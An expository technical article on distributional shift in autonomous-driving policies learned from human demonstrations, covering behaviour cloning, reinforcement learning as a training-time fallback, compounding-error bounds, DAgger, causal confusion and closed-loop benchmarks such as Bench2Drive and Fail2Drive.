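# Distributional shift in driving policies learned from human demonstrations, and reinforcement learning as a safety fallback

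## How driving policies are trained and tested

A driving policy is a learned function that takes in what a car observes and returns a driving action or a planned path. Developers usually build one by recording people driving and training a neural network to imitate them. The policy drives well in situations the recordings cover but can fail in others. Distributional shift is the difference between the situations in the training data and those the policy meets when it drives. One proposed remedy is to add reinforcement learning (RL), in which the policy also practises by trial and error, usually in a simulator, and learns to favour behaviour that earns a numerical reward, for instance for not crashing. Researchers hope that training with this reward will help the policy handle situations the recordings do not cover.

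### Learning from examples and learning from reward

At each moment, the state *s* consists of the car's position and speed, the road, and everyone else on it. The policy, written π(*a*|*s*), gives a probability to each possible action *a*. *CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017) defined an action as three numbers, for steering, throttle and brake, and an observation as a set of sensor readings, such as camera images and speed. The observation is only the part of the state that the sensors detect. Driving papers often treat the two as the same, which does little harm unless the sensors miss something important, such as a pedestrian behind a parked van. Many newer policies output the car's positions over the next few seconds instead of direct commands, and a separate controller turns that path into steering and pedal commands.

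A demonstration is a recording of human driving used as a training example. It consists of a sequence of states and the action the driver took in each. Driving logs often record the car's positions rather than the driver's pedal movements, so in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022) inferred each action by looking for the steering and acceleration that would have moved the car to its next recorded position.

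Imitation learning means training a policy to reproduce demonstrations. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, makes the recorded actions as probable as possible:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[\log \pi(a\mid s)\right]$$

*D* is the set of demonstrations, and E is the average over it. Suppose a delivery van half blocks a lane, another car approaches from the front, and the recorded driver waits. A policy that gives waiting a probability of 0.5 scores log 0.5, or −0.69, on this example. A probability of 0.9 scores −0.11, so training moves the network towards waiting. The formula has no term for the oncoming car. If half of the recorded drivers in this situation had squeezed through, the best-fitting policy would squeeze through half the time. Because the formula averages over every recorded moment, a scene that occurs three times in a million barely affects the result.

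RL starts from a reward *R*, a number that the designer attaches to each step, and looks for the policy that collects the most of it over time:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

The discount factor γ, a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The average is now taken over the states that the policy itself brings about, so the policy has to drive to learn. Dosovitskiy and colleagues rewarded speed and progress towards the goal, and penalized collision damage and straying onto the sidewalk or into the opposite lane. Nine years later, NVIDIA's *How to Post Train Autonomous Vehicle Models in Closed Loop* similarly recommends starting with a reward for progress minus penalties for safety-critical failures.

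In the van example, suppose that each step of progress earns 1 point, a crash loses 50 points and ends the run, and γ is 0.9 (these numbers are made up). Waiting five steps and then driving on is worth 5.9 points, while driving ahead for five steps and crashing on the sixth is worth −25.4. The policy can therefore learn to wait even if no human ever showed it how. But how cautious it becomes depends on the reward. Squeezing through without a crash is worth 10 points, so this reward favours squeezing through whenever the chance of a crash is below about 12 per cent, which is far more risk than a sane driver would accept.

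The value function *Q*(*s*,*a*) is the total discounted reward expected from taking action *a* in state *s* and following the policy afterwards. Nobody knows it in advance for real traffic, so actor-critic methods train a second network, the critic, to estimate it. The critic's estimate at one time step should equal the reward that follows plus the discount factor γ times its estimate at the next step, and training reduces the difference. Training also makes the policy, called the actor, more likely to choose actions with high estimated values. Because the critic is also learned, its estimates can be badly wrong in states that training seldom reached.

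*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how much one round of training can change the policy. PPO divides an action's new probability by its old one and removes the incentive to push this ratio outside a narrow band around 1. With a band from 0.8 to 1.2, raising a good action's probability from 10 to 12 per cent improves the training objective, but raising it further brings no additional improvement.

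RL needs far more data than imitation. For their 2017 comparison, Dosovitskiy and colleagues used about 14 hours of human driving for imitation and 10 million simulated steps for RL, roughly 12 days of non-stop driving, which they still considered little by RL standards. Developers now often run the two in sequence. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a first stage of imitation and a second stage, post-training, that refines the resulting policy with rewards or other feedback.

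### Open loop, closed loop and the simulators

In open loop, the policy's output does not affect its next input. A typical open-loop test plays back a recorded drive, has the policy produce a plan at each moment, and measures how far the plan lies from the path the human took. The next camera image comes from the recording, however bad the plan. In closed loop, the simulated car carries out the plan, and the next observation comes from the car's new position. Training can also be open-loop, as in behaviour cloning, or closed-loop, as RL usually is.

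Distance from the human path is a poor guide to driving quality. KE:SAI's *Making Progress Measurable* (2026) gives an example in which the human drove at 100 km/h. A plan that stays in the lane but slows to 70 km/h is 18.75 metres from the recorded path on average. A plan that swerves 1.8 metres to the right and off the road is only 0.90 metres away, so it scores about twenty times better on this measure. *NAVSIM* (2024) recounts that on nuScenes, a widely used driving dataset, a network given only the car's own motion and no view of the road once matched the best published distance errors. About three quarters of the scenes in nuScenes involve driving straight. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares the distance errors of seven policies with their closed-loop scores and finds no significant correlation (−0.36, p = 0.43), though seven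 is a small sample. *BridgeSim* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls the mismatch between open-loop and closed-loop results the open-loop to closed-loop gap.

Closed-loop testing needs a simulator, which must supply the movements of other road users and, for policies that drive from cameras, the images. In log replay, the other road users repeat their recorded movements and do not react to the tested car. Their behaviour is realistic until the tested car departs from the recording. If it brakes where the human driver kept going, the car behind may drive into it. Many benchmarks therefore count only at-fault collisions, the ones their rules attribute to the tested car.

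Reactive traffic avoids some of these false crashes. It is usually simulated with the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets each car's speed partly from the gap to the vehicle ahead. This formula only crudely approximates a human driver. When *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced it with learned drivers, rule-based planners lost the benefit they had gained from the simplified traffic, and learned planners improved.

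Neural reconstruction provides the images by turning recorded sensor data into a photorealistic 3D scene in which the simulated car can leave the recorded path. *HUGSIM* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2024) builds its scenes by 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a street as millions of small, soft-edged coloured blobs that a computer can draw from any viewpoint. Lane markings tend to warp when the viewpoint moves away from the original car's path, so HUGSIM forces patches of road to stay flat to limit this. The images are therefore hardest to get right in the off-path positions that a closed-loop test is meant to explore. Reconstruction works with replayed or reactive traffic, and HUGSIM also offers aggressive cars that choose paths towards the car being tested.

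Six simulators and benchmarks recur in the research:

- CARLA is a game-engine simulator with reactive cars and pedestrians. Dosovitskiy and colleagues scored the share of trips in which the car reached its goal in time.
- Bench2Drive runs 220 CARLA routes of about 150 metres, each with one safety-critical scenario, by the description in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (2024). Its driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for each infraction (0.60 for hitting a vehicle, 0.50 for a pedestrian), and its success rate counts routes finished with no infraction at all.
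- nuPlan, which Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024), in *Towards learning-based planning*, built from 1,282 hours of real driving, mostly tests privileged planners, which receive exact positions of objects and roads instead of camera or lidar data. Its closed-loop score covers at-fault collisions, staying on the road and in the right direction, progress, time to collision, speed limits and comfort.
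- NAVSIM takes one plan from real sensor data, holds it fixed for four seconds against replayed traffic, and scores collisions, road-keeping, progress, time to collision and comfort.
- HUGSIM runs in closed loop in reconstructed scenes and multiplies a similar safety and comfort score by the share of the route completed.
- AlpaSim, NVIDIA's open-source simulator, also runs in closed loop in reconstructed scenes. NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* presents a public challenge on it that measures how long a policy drives without an at-fault incident.

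NAVSIM sits awkwardly between the two loops. It simulates consequences, but the policy never gets to respond to them. The formula is worth knowing because developers now use it as an RL reward as well as a test:

$$\text{PDM Score} = NC \times DAC \times \frac{5\,EP + 5\,TTC + 2\,C}{12}$$

*NC* is 0 if the car has an at-fault collision with a road user, and *DAC* is 0 if it leaves the drivable area. If either is 0, the whole score is 0. Otherwise, the score also depends on progress (*EP*), time to collision (*TTC*) and comfort (*C*). Wang and colleagues found that this score ranks eight policies much as Bench2Drive does, with a correlation of 0.90.

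A closed-loop score can still mislead. In *Comfortably Stuck*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) found that Bench2Drive's default controller sometimes discards the policy's steering and aims the car at the next point on the route. When they disabled this override on a ten-route subset, the driving score of UniAD, a much-cited policy, fell from 53.42 to 19.76, while the score of VAD, another policy, hardly changed. A dummy policy that ignored its sensors and followed the route at a constant speed scored 48.57 under the default rules. Differences of a few points on this benchmark deserve little weight unless the controller was prevented from overriding the policy's steering.

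### Two kinds of shift and two kinds of fallback

Suppose a policy steers slightly too far to the right on a long curve, and after a few seconds the car is 40 cm out of its lane. The human drivers kept to the lane, so the recordings contain few examples of the view from there or of the steering that brings a car back. The policy's next action is therefore a worse guess than its last, and it may carry the car farther out. On an ordinary road, the policy's own errors have taken the car to a state the human drivers rarely visited. This is policy-induced shift, which many papers call covariate shift.

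Now suppose the policy has driven flawlessly and comes round a bend to find hay bales across the road. This is a novel situation, meaning one that the training data do not contain, and better steering beforehand would not have prevented it. Researchers call any state that the data cover poorly out-of-distribution (OOD), whether the car drifted into it or encountered something new. Evidence about drift is therefore easily mistaken for evidence about novel situations.

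An imperfect policy drifts by itself, so closed-loop training gives it plenty of practice at correcting drift, usually by steering back. It gets practice with unusual objects, such as hay bales, only if the logs include them or somebody adds them to the simulator.

"Fallback" also has two meanings. A training-time fallback is a reward term in the training objective that dominates where demonstrations are scarce. Lu and colleagues at the self-driving company Waymo trained a policy on a weighted sum of the two objectives above. Both terms shape the policy where demonstrations are plentiful, but only the reward does where there are none. After training, the car runs a single network, with no separate system that switches on in unfamiliar situations.

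A run-time fallback is a separate component that chooses, replaces or vetoes the main policy's plan while the car drives, such as a set of hand-written rules that rejects any path leading into an obstacle. Lu and colleagues distinguished their method from this kind of fallback and noted that the two could work together.

In their conclusions, though, they described RL as "a fail-safe for handling out-of-distribution safety scenarios". Engineers normally use "fail-safe" for something that acts when another part has failed, like the springs that clamp a lorry's brakes when the air pressure drops. The Waymo policy contains no such part. Its reward could shape behaviour only in the states that came up during training, and in others similar enough for the network to generalise to them. Only a test can show whether a road full of hay bales is similar enough.

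## How small errors carry the car away from the recorded data

A car travelling at 20 metres per second with a one-degree heading error drifts sideways by about 35 cm every second. This can cause policy-induced shift within a second or two, because the recordings contain few examples of steering back.

Errors in driving cascade because each decision helps to determine the next input, as Bagnell (2015) explains in *An Invitation to Imitation*. By contrast, when a program that sorts photographs mislabels one, the next is no harder to label. Some driving errors cascade faster than others because, as Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh (2023) note in *Data Quality in Imitation Learning*, a small error in the action can cause a disproportionately large change in the next state. For example, a steering error of half a degree matters much more on an icy bend than in a car park.

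### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad the cascade can get. They considered a drive of *T* decisions, each given a penalty between 0 (fine) and 1 (worst possible). Let *e<sub>t</sub>* be the probability that the policy chooses a different action from the human at step *t*, in the states the human reaches at that step. The error rate *e* is the average of these probabilities, so they add up to *Te*.

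Now start the policy and the human from the same place, with the same traffic and the same gusts of wind. While they choose the same actions, they stay in the same states. The chance that the policy first departs from the human at step *t* is therefore at most *e<sub>t</sub>*. After that, its accuracy on the human's states guarantees nothing. In the worst case, all of the remaining *T* − *t* + 1 steps cost 1 each. Writing *J* for the expected total cost of a drive and π\* for the human's policy:

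$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^*)\;\le\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}e_t\,(T-t+1)\;\le\;T\sum_{t=1}^{T}e_t\;=\;T^2e$$

With *T* = 100 (ten seconds of driving at ten decisions a second) and *e* = 0.001, the policy makes 0.1 errors per drive on average in the states the human visits. In closed loop, it may lose up to 10 units more than the human, which is 100 times the average error count. The loss reaches 10 units only if all the risk falls on the first step, as a 10 per cent chance of ruining all 100 steps. If the risk is the same at every step, the policy can lose at most about 4.9 units.

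Suppose a straight lane has a gravel verge, and each step on the gravel adds a penalty of 1. The human driver holds the wheel straight and never leaves the lane, so the recordings don't show that on the gravel she would steer left and be back in one step. The policy learns to hold the wheel straight everywhere. Once in a thousand steps it steers right by mistake, and then it drives straight along the gravel until the run ends. Its expected penalty over 100 steps is about 5, compared with about 0.1 for a policy that steers back at once. This example adapts a two-state one from *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021).

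The bound holds when the penalty for each step has a maximum, each action is counted as either matching the human's or not, and *e* is the true error rate on new drives by the same human, which may be higher than the error on the training examples. The roads and traffic must also resemble those in the recordings, so the bound covers drift but not novel situations such as a road blocked by hay bales.

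For much ordinary driving, the bound is very loose. Human drivers wander a little within their lane and correct themselves, so the recordings contain small recoveries. Bagnell suggests reading *T* as an effective horizon, the time over which one mistake can keep having effects, rather than as the number of decisions in a drive. If the effects of a mistake die out after five steps, the 0.1 expected errors add roughly 0.5 units in total, however long the rest of the drive lasts.

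### Letting the policy drive while the human corrects it

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, noted that for some problems the quadratic bound cannot be improved. They proposed getting the missing examples from the human. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), runs as follows:

1. Record the human driving and train a first policy on the recordings.
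2. Let the current policy drive, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the human what she would have done in each of those states. The car does not carry out her answers.
4. Add these examples to all the earlier ones and train a new policy on the whole collection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, and keep the policy that does best in validation.

In early rounds, the human may make some of the decisions herself, because a bad first policy wastes time in states that a better one would never reach.

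Ross and colleagues trained a policy to drive in Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track that floats in space and has no barriers. The policy steered five times a second from an image of 25 by 19 pixels. When they trained it only on a human's laps, the kart fell off the track three or four times a lap, by Bagnell's account. Adding more laps did not help, since the laps were nearly all alike and rarely showed a recovery. After 15 rounds of DAgger, at one lap per round, the kart had stopped falling off.

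In their second game, Super Mario Bros., the cloned policy sometimes drifted from the demonstrations without swerving. The expert, a planning program, always jumped over obstacles from a good distance, so the demonstrations contained no examples of Mario right against an obstacle. The cloned policy sometimes ended up in that position and stayed there.

The guarantee for DAgger uses a different error rate. Here *e* is the policy's error rate in the states that *it* reaches. Let *u* be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the human drives from then on. Begin with a drive in which the human makes every decision, then give the policy the first step, then the first two, and so on. Each extra step changes the outcome only if the policy's choice at that step differs from the human's, and the difference costs at most *u*. After *T* such changes, the policy is driving the whole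 way:

$$J(\pi)\;\le\;J(\pi^*)+u\,T\,e$$

With the gravel verge, *u* is 1 because the human gets back on the road in one step, so the bound is 0.1 units for the same *T* and *e*. If getting back took five steps, the bound would be 0.5. If the verge were a cliff instead, *u* would be 100 and the bound would be 10 again, so DAgger would give no improvement. DAgger reduces the growth from quadratic to linear only if a competent driver could recover from the policy's mistakes.

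The theorem guarantees only that at least one of the policies trained across the rounds is good, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to *uT*. The proof also requires a strongly convex training loss, which neural networks don't have. Bagnell reports that the method works well in practice anyway. A policy that must handle the gravel as well as the lane may also have a higher error rate than one that handles only the lane.

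Step 3 is awkward with a real driver. In *Learning from Interventions*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020) explain that the expert's steering has no effect on the car while she is labelling, so she responds late and over-corrects. She also has to label many states that no good driver would get into. Randomly switching control between the human and the policy is no better. Belkhale and colleagues say this is unnatural for the demonstrator and makes the driving noisier.

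A more natural arrangement is for the person to act like a driving instructor, who watches, takes over when she dislikes what the car is doing, brings it back on course and gives back control. Spencer and colleagues' 2020 method learns from these takeovers and treats the absence of one as a sign that the car was driving well enough. In their driving tests, both simulated and real, the policy learned to avoid collisions from about one minute of human control. A planning program can replace the human, as in the Mario experiment, if the developer has one that drives well and a simulator to run it in.

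### Perturbed demonstrations

Long before DAgger, developers had found an easier remedy, which was to create the missing examples artificially. Dean Pomerleau's ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a Carnegie Mellon van at the end of the 1980s, already had the drift problem. Pomerleau shifted and rotated camera images so that the van appeared to be to one side of its real position, and he paired each altered image with the steering that would bring the van back.

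NVIDIA did something similar in 2016 with two extra cameras, mounted to the left and right of the main one, which recorded the road from off-centre positions while a person drove normally. The engineers relabelled those images with steering that would return the car to its course within two seconds. They produced further viewpoints in software by treating the ground as flat, which distorts anything above it, such as other cars.

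ChauffeurNet, which Waymo researchers published in 2018, used a top-down drawing of the scene instead of camera images, so its developers could move the car without distorting the input. They displaced it partway through a recorded drive and fitted a smooth path back to the original route. Some of these altered drives ended in a collision or off the road, and the training objective penalised those outcomes. The developers reported that plain imitation was not good enough even with 30 million examples, about 60 days of continuous driving.

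A network trained on displaced images with corrected labels learns how steering should change as the car's position changes. *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning* (Aboudonia and Hovakimyan, 2026) builds on a method that trains this relationship directly, by requiring the policy to match both the expert's actions and the derivatives of those actions with respect to the state. The guarantee requires a stable expert, meaning that small disturbances fade when the expert is in control. It also requires the derivatives, which a computer controller can supply but a driving log does not. The test case was a simulated drone.

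Manufactured recoveries cover the displacements that the developer thought of, and a formula supplies their labels. They work well for a car that is 40 cm out of its lane. But they add no new objects to the recording, so a shifted copy of a drive on an empty road still shows an empty road. Gahlawat, Aboudonia and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning*, point out that even a perfect imitator would meet unfamiliar states, because of outside disturbances and differences between the real vehicle and the model of it. They use a separate controller to handle these disturbances and differences.

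### When errors compound and when they do not

Behaviour cloning often works much better than the *T*²*e* bound suggests. The bound multiplies the chance that the policy departs from the human at some point, which is at most *Te*, by the resulting loss, which is at most *T*. Later results bound one or the other under different conditions.

Spencer and colleagues (2021) distinguished three regimes, assuming unlimited data. In the easy regime, the network can represent the expert's policy exactly, so more data drives *e* towards zero and leaves no error to compound. They found that most standard imitation benchmarks fall in this regime. With 25 expert runs, cloning scored 500 out of 500 at balancing a pole. With a simulated hopping robot, it scored 3,258 against the expert's 3,554. Success on such benchmarks is poor evidence about driving, where the human may be reacting to something the car's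 sensors do not detect.

In the other two regimes, the network cannot copy the expert exactly, so some error remains. The effect of that error depends on the coverage of the recordings. Let *C* be the largest value, over all states, of the policy's visit frequency divided by the expert's. The extra cost of cloning is at most *TCue* or *T*²*e*, whichever is smaller. Suppose the policy is 40 cm out of its lane once in 500 moments and the expert once in 10,000. If no other state has a higher ratio, *C* is 20, and with *u* = 1 the bound falls from 10 units to 2. In the hard regime, the policy reaches some state that the expert never visits, so *C* is infinite and the quadratic bound applies again unless the expert can be consulted again.

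When *C* is finite, a simulator can replace the expert. The developer runs the policy in simulation to see which states it reaches, then gives more weight to the recorded examples from those states. Spencer and colleagues proved that the error then grows only linearly if the estimated weights are accurate. They could not show much improvement because cloning already did so well on the benchmarks. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) addresses the same mismatch between learner and expert. If the learner cannot reproduce the expert's behaviour, it helps to practise also in states that good policies within its abilities would reach.

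Foster and colleagues (2024) revised the other factor, the chance of departing at all. They studied cloning with the log-loss, the log-probability objective that behaviour cloning normally uses. In a simplified version of their argument, there is a fixed list of candidate policies, one of which is the expert's, and the expert always does the same thing in the same state. If a candidate would depart from the expert somewhere in 5 per cent of drives, the chance that it agrees with all of 200 recorded drives is 0.95 to the power of 200, or about 1 in 28,000, so training will almost certainly reject it. This calculation does not depend on the length of a drive.

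Ross and Bagnell held *e* fixed while *T* grew. But if the number of recorded drives is fixed, longer drives supply more examples, so *e* can fall as *T* rises and *Te* does not have to grow. The extra cost is then at most linear in *T*. If the total cost of a drive has a fixed ceiling, the extra cost does not have to grow with *T* at all. The two results are compatible, but the newer one requires the expert's policy to be among the candidate policies, as in Spencer and colleagues' easy regime.

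Both results also count each action as either right or wrong, which suits discrete choices such as "turn left" and "turn right" but not a continuous steering angle. A policy that differs from the human by a hundredth of a degree at every step is counted as wrong every time, so *e* equals 1. The quadratic bound still holds, but it allows an extra cost of *T*², which is uninformative because no drive can cost more than *T*.

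For continuous actions, the size of the errors matters, and so does whether the physical system shrinks or amplifies them. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that amplification can be severe even in systems that settle down both when left alone and when the expert controls them. In the systems they constructed, any smooth, deterministic policy learned from the recordings can have a larger error in use than on the expert's states, by a factor that grows like 1.05 to the power of *T*, the number of steps, until it reaches a ceiling. 1.05 to the power of *T* is about 130 for 100 steps and over 2 million for 300.

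The construction uses two systems that look identical in the recordings but respond differently in directions the expert never explored. The correction that steadies one destabilises the other, and the learner cannot determine from the recordings which system it is controlling. Applying no control input would be safe in both systems but would not imitate the expert. In a simulation of such a system, applying no input eventually outperformed every learned policy.

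Adding a reward does not remove the difficulty. The proof also covers offline RL, in which a policy learns from recordings and a reward but never practises, as long as the policy is of the same smooth kind. The policy still lacks information about how the system responds off the expert's path. Knowing the dynamics would supply that information, and practice might too.

Simchowitz and colleagues also identified ways to avoid the exponential growth. One is to have the expert visit a sufficiently spread-out set of states, which perturbed demonstrations try to achieve. Another is action chunking, in which the policy commits to several actions at a time and carries them out without using new observations. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) adds that predicting several steps does not help if the car carries out only the first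 and then plans again, which is how many driving policies work. A car that carries out the whole chunk, however, cannot react to pedestrians until the chunk ends.

If the system is unstable when left alone, chunking is generally not enough either. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that in the worst case no algorithm can avoid exponential growth in error using ordinary expert recordings alone. The 2025 work on chunking recommends adding noise while the expert demonstrates, so that the recordings include real corrections. The theorems prove that such systems exist, but not that lane-keeping is one of them. A car with a small heading error drifts away from its lane at a steady rate, which is slower than exponential growth, though the steering policy can make the drift worse.

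Anything that changes the car's actions after training can cause the same kind of shift. Geiger and Straehle (2022), in *Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning*, analysed a safety layer that replaces unsafe actions with safe ones. If developers add the layer only after training, its corrections may take the car to states the policy never learned to handle. The imitation error can then grow quadratically with the length of the drive, whereas it grows linearly if the policy trains with the layer in place. Their proof assumes a finite number of states and actions.

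### Open-loop error and closed-loop driving

An open-loop test measures the policy's error in the states the human driver visited. Suppose two policies on the road with the gravel verge each steer off the lane once in a thousand steps. The first then steers back from the gravel, while the second drives straight on. The recordings contain no driving on gravel, so both policies get the same open-loop score. In closed loop, the first accumulates a penalty of about 0.1 units per 100 steps and the second about 5.

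Bagnell describes this happening with the kart. The policy's error on held-out laps was close to its error on the training laps, which normally suggests that learning went well, and a simple linear predictor was adequate for the task. The kart still left the track several times a lap. Wang and colleagues compared full-scale driving policies and found no significant correlation between distance errors and closed-loop scores.

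A better open-loop score does not necessarily mean better closed-loop driving. In the Lao Siji paper, planners that score about 90 out of 100 on NAVSIM score only 0.19 to 0.35 in AlpaSim, which uses a different scale. AlpaSim's reconstructed images may account for some of the difficulty, but AlpaSim also makes the policy keep planning from positions that its own errors produced, which NAVSIM does not.

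## New situations and misleading cues in recorded driving

If an event happens on average once in a million miles, about nine in ten sets of recordings covering 100,000 miles will contain no example of it. A policy trained on one of those sets may hold its lane perfectly, but its training data included no demonstration of how to respond to the event.

### How many rare events the logs contain

If an event happens *r* times per mile and the logs cover *m* miles, the expected number of examples is *rm*. If the events are independent and the logs come from the same mix of roads that the policy will drive on, the chance of having no example at all is

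$$P(\text{no example})=e^{-rm}$$

With *rm* = 0.1, this is 0.905.

Rare events missing from the logs matter because there are many kinds of them, even though missing any one kind would hardly matter. If there were 1,000 kinds, such as a mattress falling off a van or a horse on a roundabout, and each happened once in a million miles, then 100,000 miles of logs would contain about 100 rare events of 95 different kinds. The other 905 kinds would be missing. A car trained on these logs would meet one of the missing kinds about every 1,100 miles, which is roughly a month's driving for an average American. Logs ten times as long would still lack 368 kinds, and the car would meet one of those about every 2,700 miles, so these encounters would be only about two and a half times rarer.

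KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) describes a policy trained on about 1,800 hours of public recordings, and gives 80,000 hours for Alpamayo 1, a driving model from NVIDIA. At an average of 30 mph, those are 54,000 miles and 2.4 million miles. An event that happens once in a million miles would appear, on average, 0.05 times in the data for KE:SAI's policy and 2.4 times in the data for Alpamayo 1. According to KE:SAI, NVIDIA probably selected its 80,000 hours from more than a million. Selection helps because a million hours at the same speed would contain about 30 examples, though someone would have to find them.

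The examples also have to affect the policy. If each of the 2.4 examples lasts ten seconds, they make up one 12-millionth of the 80,000 hours, and behaviour cloning averages over all of it. Developers can give such moments more weight in training, but only if the recordings include them.

### Recordings with no crashes in them

Careful drivers slow down early and keep their distance, so their logs rarely contain a crash or a recovery from a near miss, which leaves the policy with few negative examples. If 1,000 recorded drivers all pass a parked lorry with a metre to spare, the policy can learn that a metre is normal, but not that 20 cm is dangerous and two metres is generous, because neither distance appears in the data.

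*RoG-DAgger* (Zhong, Sicking and colleagues, 2026) measured this gap for SimLingo, a policy that drives from one front camera and can also describe its decisions in words. It used time to collision, the number of seconds until two road users would hit each other if both kept moving as they were. Very short times were rare in SimLingo's training data but common when SimLingo drove the Bench2Drive routes itself, and collisions accounted for roughly 80 per cent of the routes it failed. Some of this is drift, but the training data also has few examples of how to recover once the car is that close to other traffic.

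Simulated demonstrations can be even more one-sided than human ones, because developers usually keep only the successful drives. *PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) trained a policy on about 500,000 moments from such drives. The training data contained no crashes, so after a collision the policy often kept accelerating as it would in normal driving and hit something else.

### Causal confusion

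Even where the logs cover a hazard, the policy can learn to respond to the wrong cue. In 2019, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine described a policy trained on camera images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. Braking lasts for many frames, so the light predicts braking almost perfectly in the recordings, and it is much easier to detect than a pedestrian stepping off a kerb. The policy therefore learns to brake when the light is on. When the policy drives the car itself, it never starts braking, because the light comes on only after the car brakes.

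De Haan and his co-authors called this causal confusion, meaning that the policy relies on something that accompanies the right action in the recordings but does not cause it. Covering the dashboard would improve the policy, even though it would have less information. An open-loop test would not reveal the fault, because the human is still doing the braking and the dashboard light still comes on in time. They proposed training the policy to work with different subsets of its inputs, then finding the right subset by letting the policy drive or by asking an expert.

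Spencer and colleagues argued in 2021 that this is policy-induced shift, because the policy's own decisions affect what it sees next. That seems right for the brake light, so practice in closed loop should expose the fault quickly. But a misleading cue can also come from the world. If every roadworks in the recordings has orange cones, the policy can learn to steer around cones rather than obstacles, and practice among the same roadworks will not correct it.

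A car's own speed can mislead a policy in a similar way. In 2019, Codevilla, Santana, López and Gaidon described the inertia problem, in which a policy that has stopped the car tends to keep it stopped. Suppose the log stores four frames a second and the driver waits for 30 seconds at a red light. In 119 of the 120 frames that show a stationary car, the right action is to stay put. A policy that uses only the car's speed and never moves off is right in more than 99 per cent of these frames, but it stays stopped when the light turns green. If it instead samples actions from the learned probabilities, it has a 1 in 120 chance of moving off at each frame, whatever colour the light is.

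The copycat problem is the same failure in a moving car, where the policy learns to repeat its last action. Steering and speed barely change from one frame to the next, so the last action nearly always predicts the next one well, except when the driver has to react to something. KE:SAI notes that such a policy keeps its speed when the car ahead slows down and then brakes too late.

### How recent training recipes treat misleading cues

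KE:SAI's recipe, released in November 2026, withholds the tempting inputs until the network has learned to do without them. Training has three stages:

1. The network learns to detect lanes and road users from camera images, without knowing the car's speed.
2. A planner joins it and learns to drive. It now receives the car's speed, but no directions.
3. The planner also receives up to three target points, which mark the intended route 40, 60 and 80 metres ahead.

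Target points show which way to go at a fork. They can also mislead, because steering towards a point is easier than interpreting an image, and policies have followed points that lay off the road. In the last stage, KE:SAI therefore hides each of the three points with a probability of 91 per cent. All three are missing in about 75 per cent of examples (0.91 cubed), so the planner has to keep using the cameras. For the same amount of computing, introducing the points late worked better than supplying them from the start. The network also receives the camera image from one second earlier, which shows how the scene has been moving.

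A cruder remedy is to leave the cue out. PlanT 2.0 does not receive its own current speed, because in early experiments that input did more harm, through causal confusion, than good. But without it, the policy apparently learned to guess its speed from the speed limit. When Gerstenecker and colleagues raised the limit in a scene with a crossing pedestrian, the policy planned to stop closer to the pedestrian.

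PlanT 2.0 is a privileged planner, so its developers could move a car or delete a cone in its input and see how the plan changed. They found a misleading cue almost exactly like the brake light. The demonstrations came from PDM-Lite, a hand-written driving program with access to the simulator's exact state. PDM-Lite pulls out around an obstacle only when the oncoming lane is clear, so in its drives a car that has begun to turn out always has a clear road. When the developers rotated PlanT's car by 10 to 15 degrees in front of an obstacle, its planned speed jumped to normal driving speed despite oncoming traffic. Training on shifted and rotated positions had reduced how much the planner relied on this cue but had not eliminated the problem.

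Other habits came from the sameness of the demonstrations:

- PlanT 2.0 steered around a construction site even after the developers had moved it to the opposite lane or beside the road. When they removed the cones and left the large warning sign in the lane, it drove straight at the sign.
- PDM-Lite always changes lanes along much the same curve. From a normal distance PlanT copied the curve successfully, but from closer up it did not steer more sharply and its path ran into the obstacle.
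- In one CARLA scenario, a parked car pulls out in front of the tested car. PlanT learned to recognise the arrangement of parked cars and to brake before anything moved. CARLA times the parked car's move by the tested car's speed, so early braking delayed it. With the parked car less than six metres away, PlanT planned to drive at 36 km/h and hit it.

The policy scored 92.4 on Bench2Drive, against 97.0 for PDM-Lite itself, so most of these habits do little harm on familiar routes. Gerstenecker and colleagues caution that some of the habits may be specific to CARLA. Human drivers vary more than a program does, so policies trained on human logs probably learn weaker versions of the same shortcuts.

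RL might help with some of these problems. Yang, Jia and colleagues argue in *Raw2Drive* that it can mitigate both causal confusion and distributional shift. The case is good for the inertia problem, because a car that sits at a green light earns no reward for progress, and for the brake light, because a car that never brakes soon crashes. It is weaker for the cones, because a policy earns as much reward for avoiding cones as for avoiding obstacles if the two always appear together.

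### The Fail2Drive benchmark

Testing for such shortcuts requires situations that differ from the training data in a controlled way. The benchmark *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, April 2026) provides these through 100 pairs of CARLA routes, with an average route length of 219 metres. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one is an ordinary CARLA route and the other adds one change, drawn from 17 new classes of scenario. Developers may not train on the new scenarios or objects, but they may start from models pretrained on other data, such as internet images.

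The benchmark reports the driving score and the success rate, both as defined for Bench2Drive, and combines them in a harmonic mean:

$$HM=\frac{2\times DS\times SR}{DS+SR}$$

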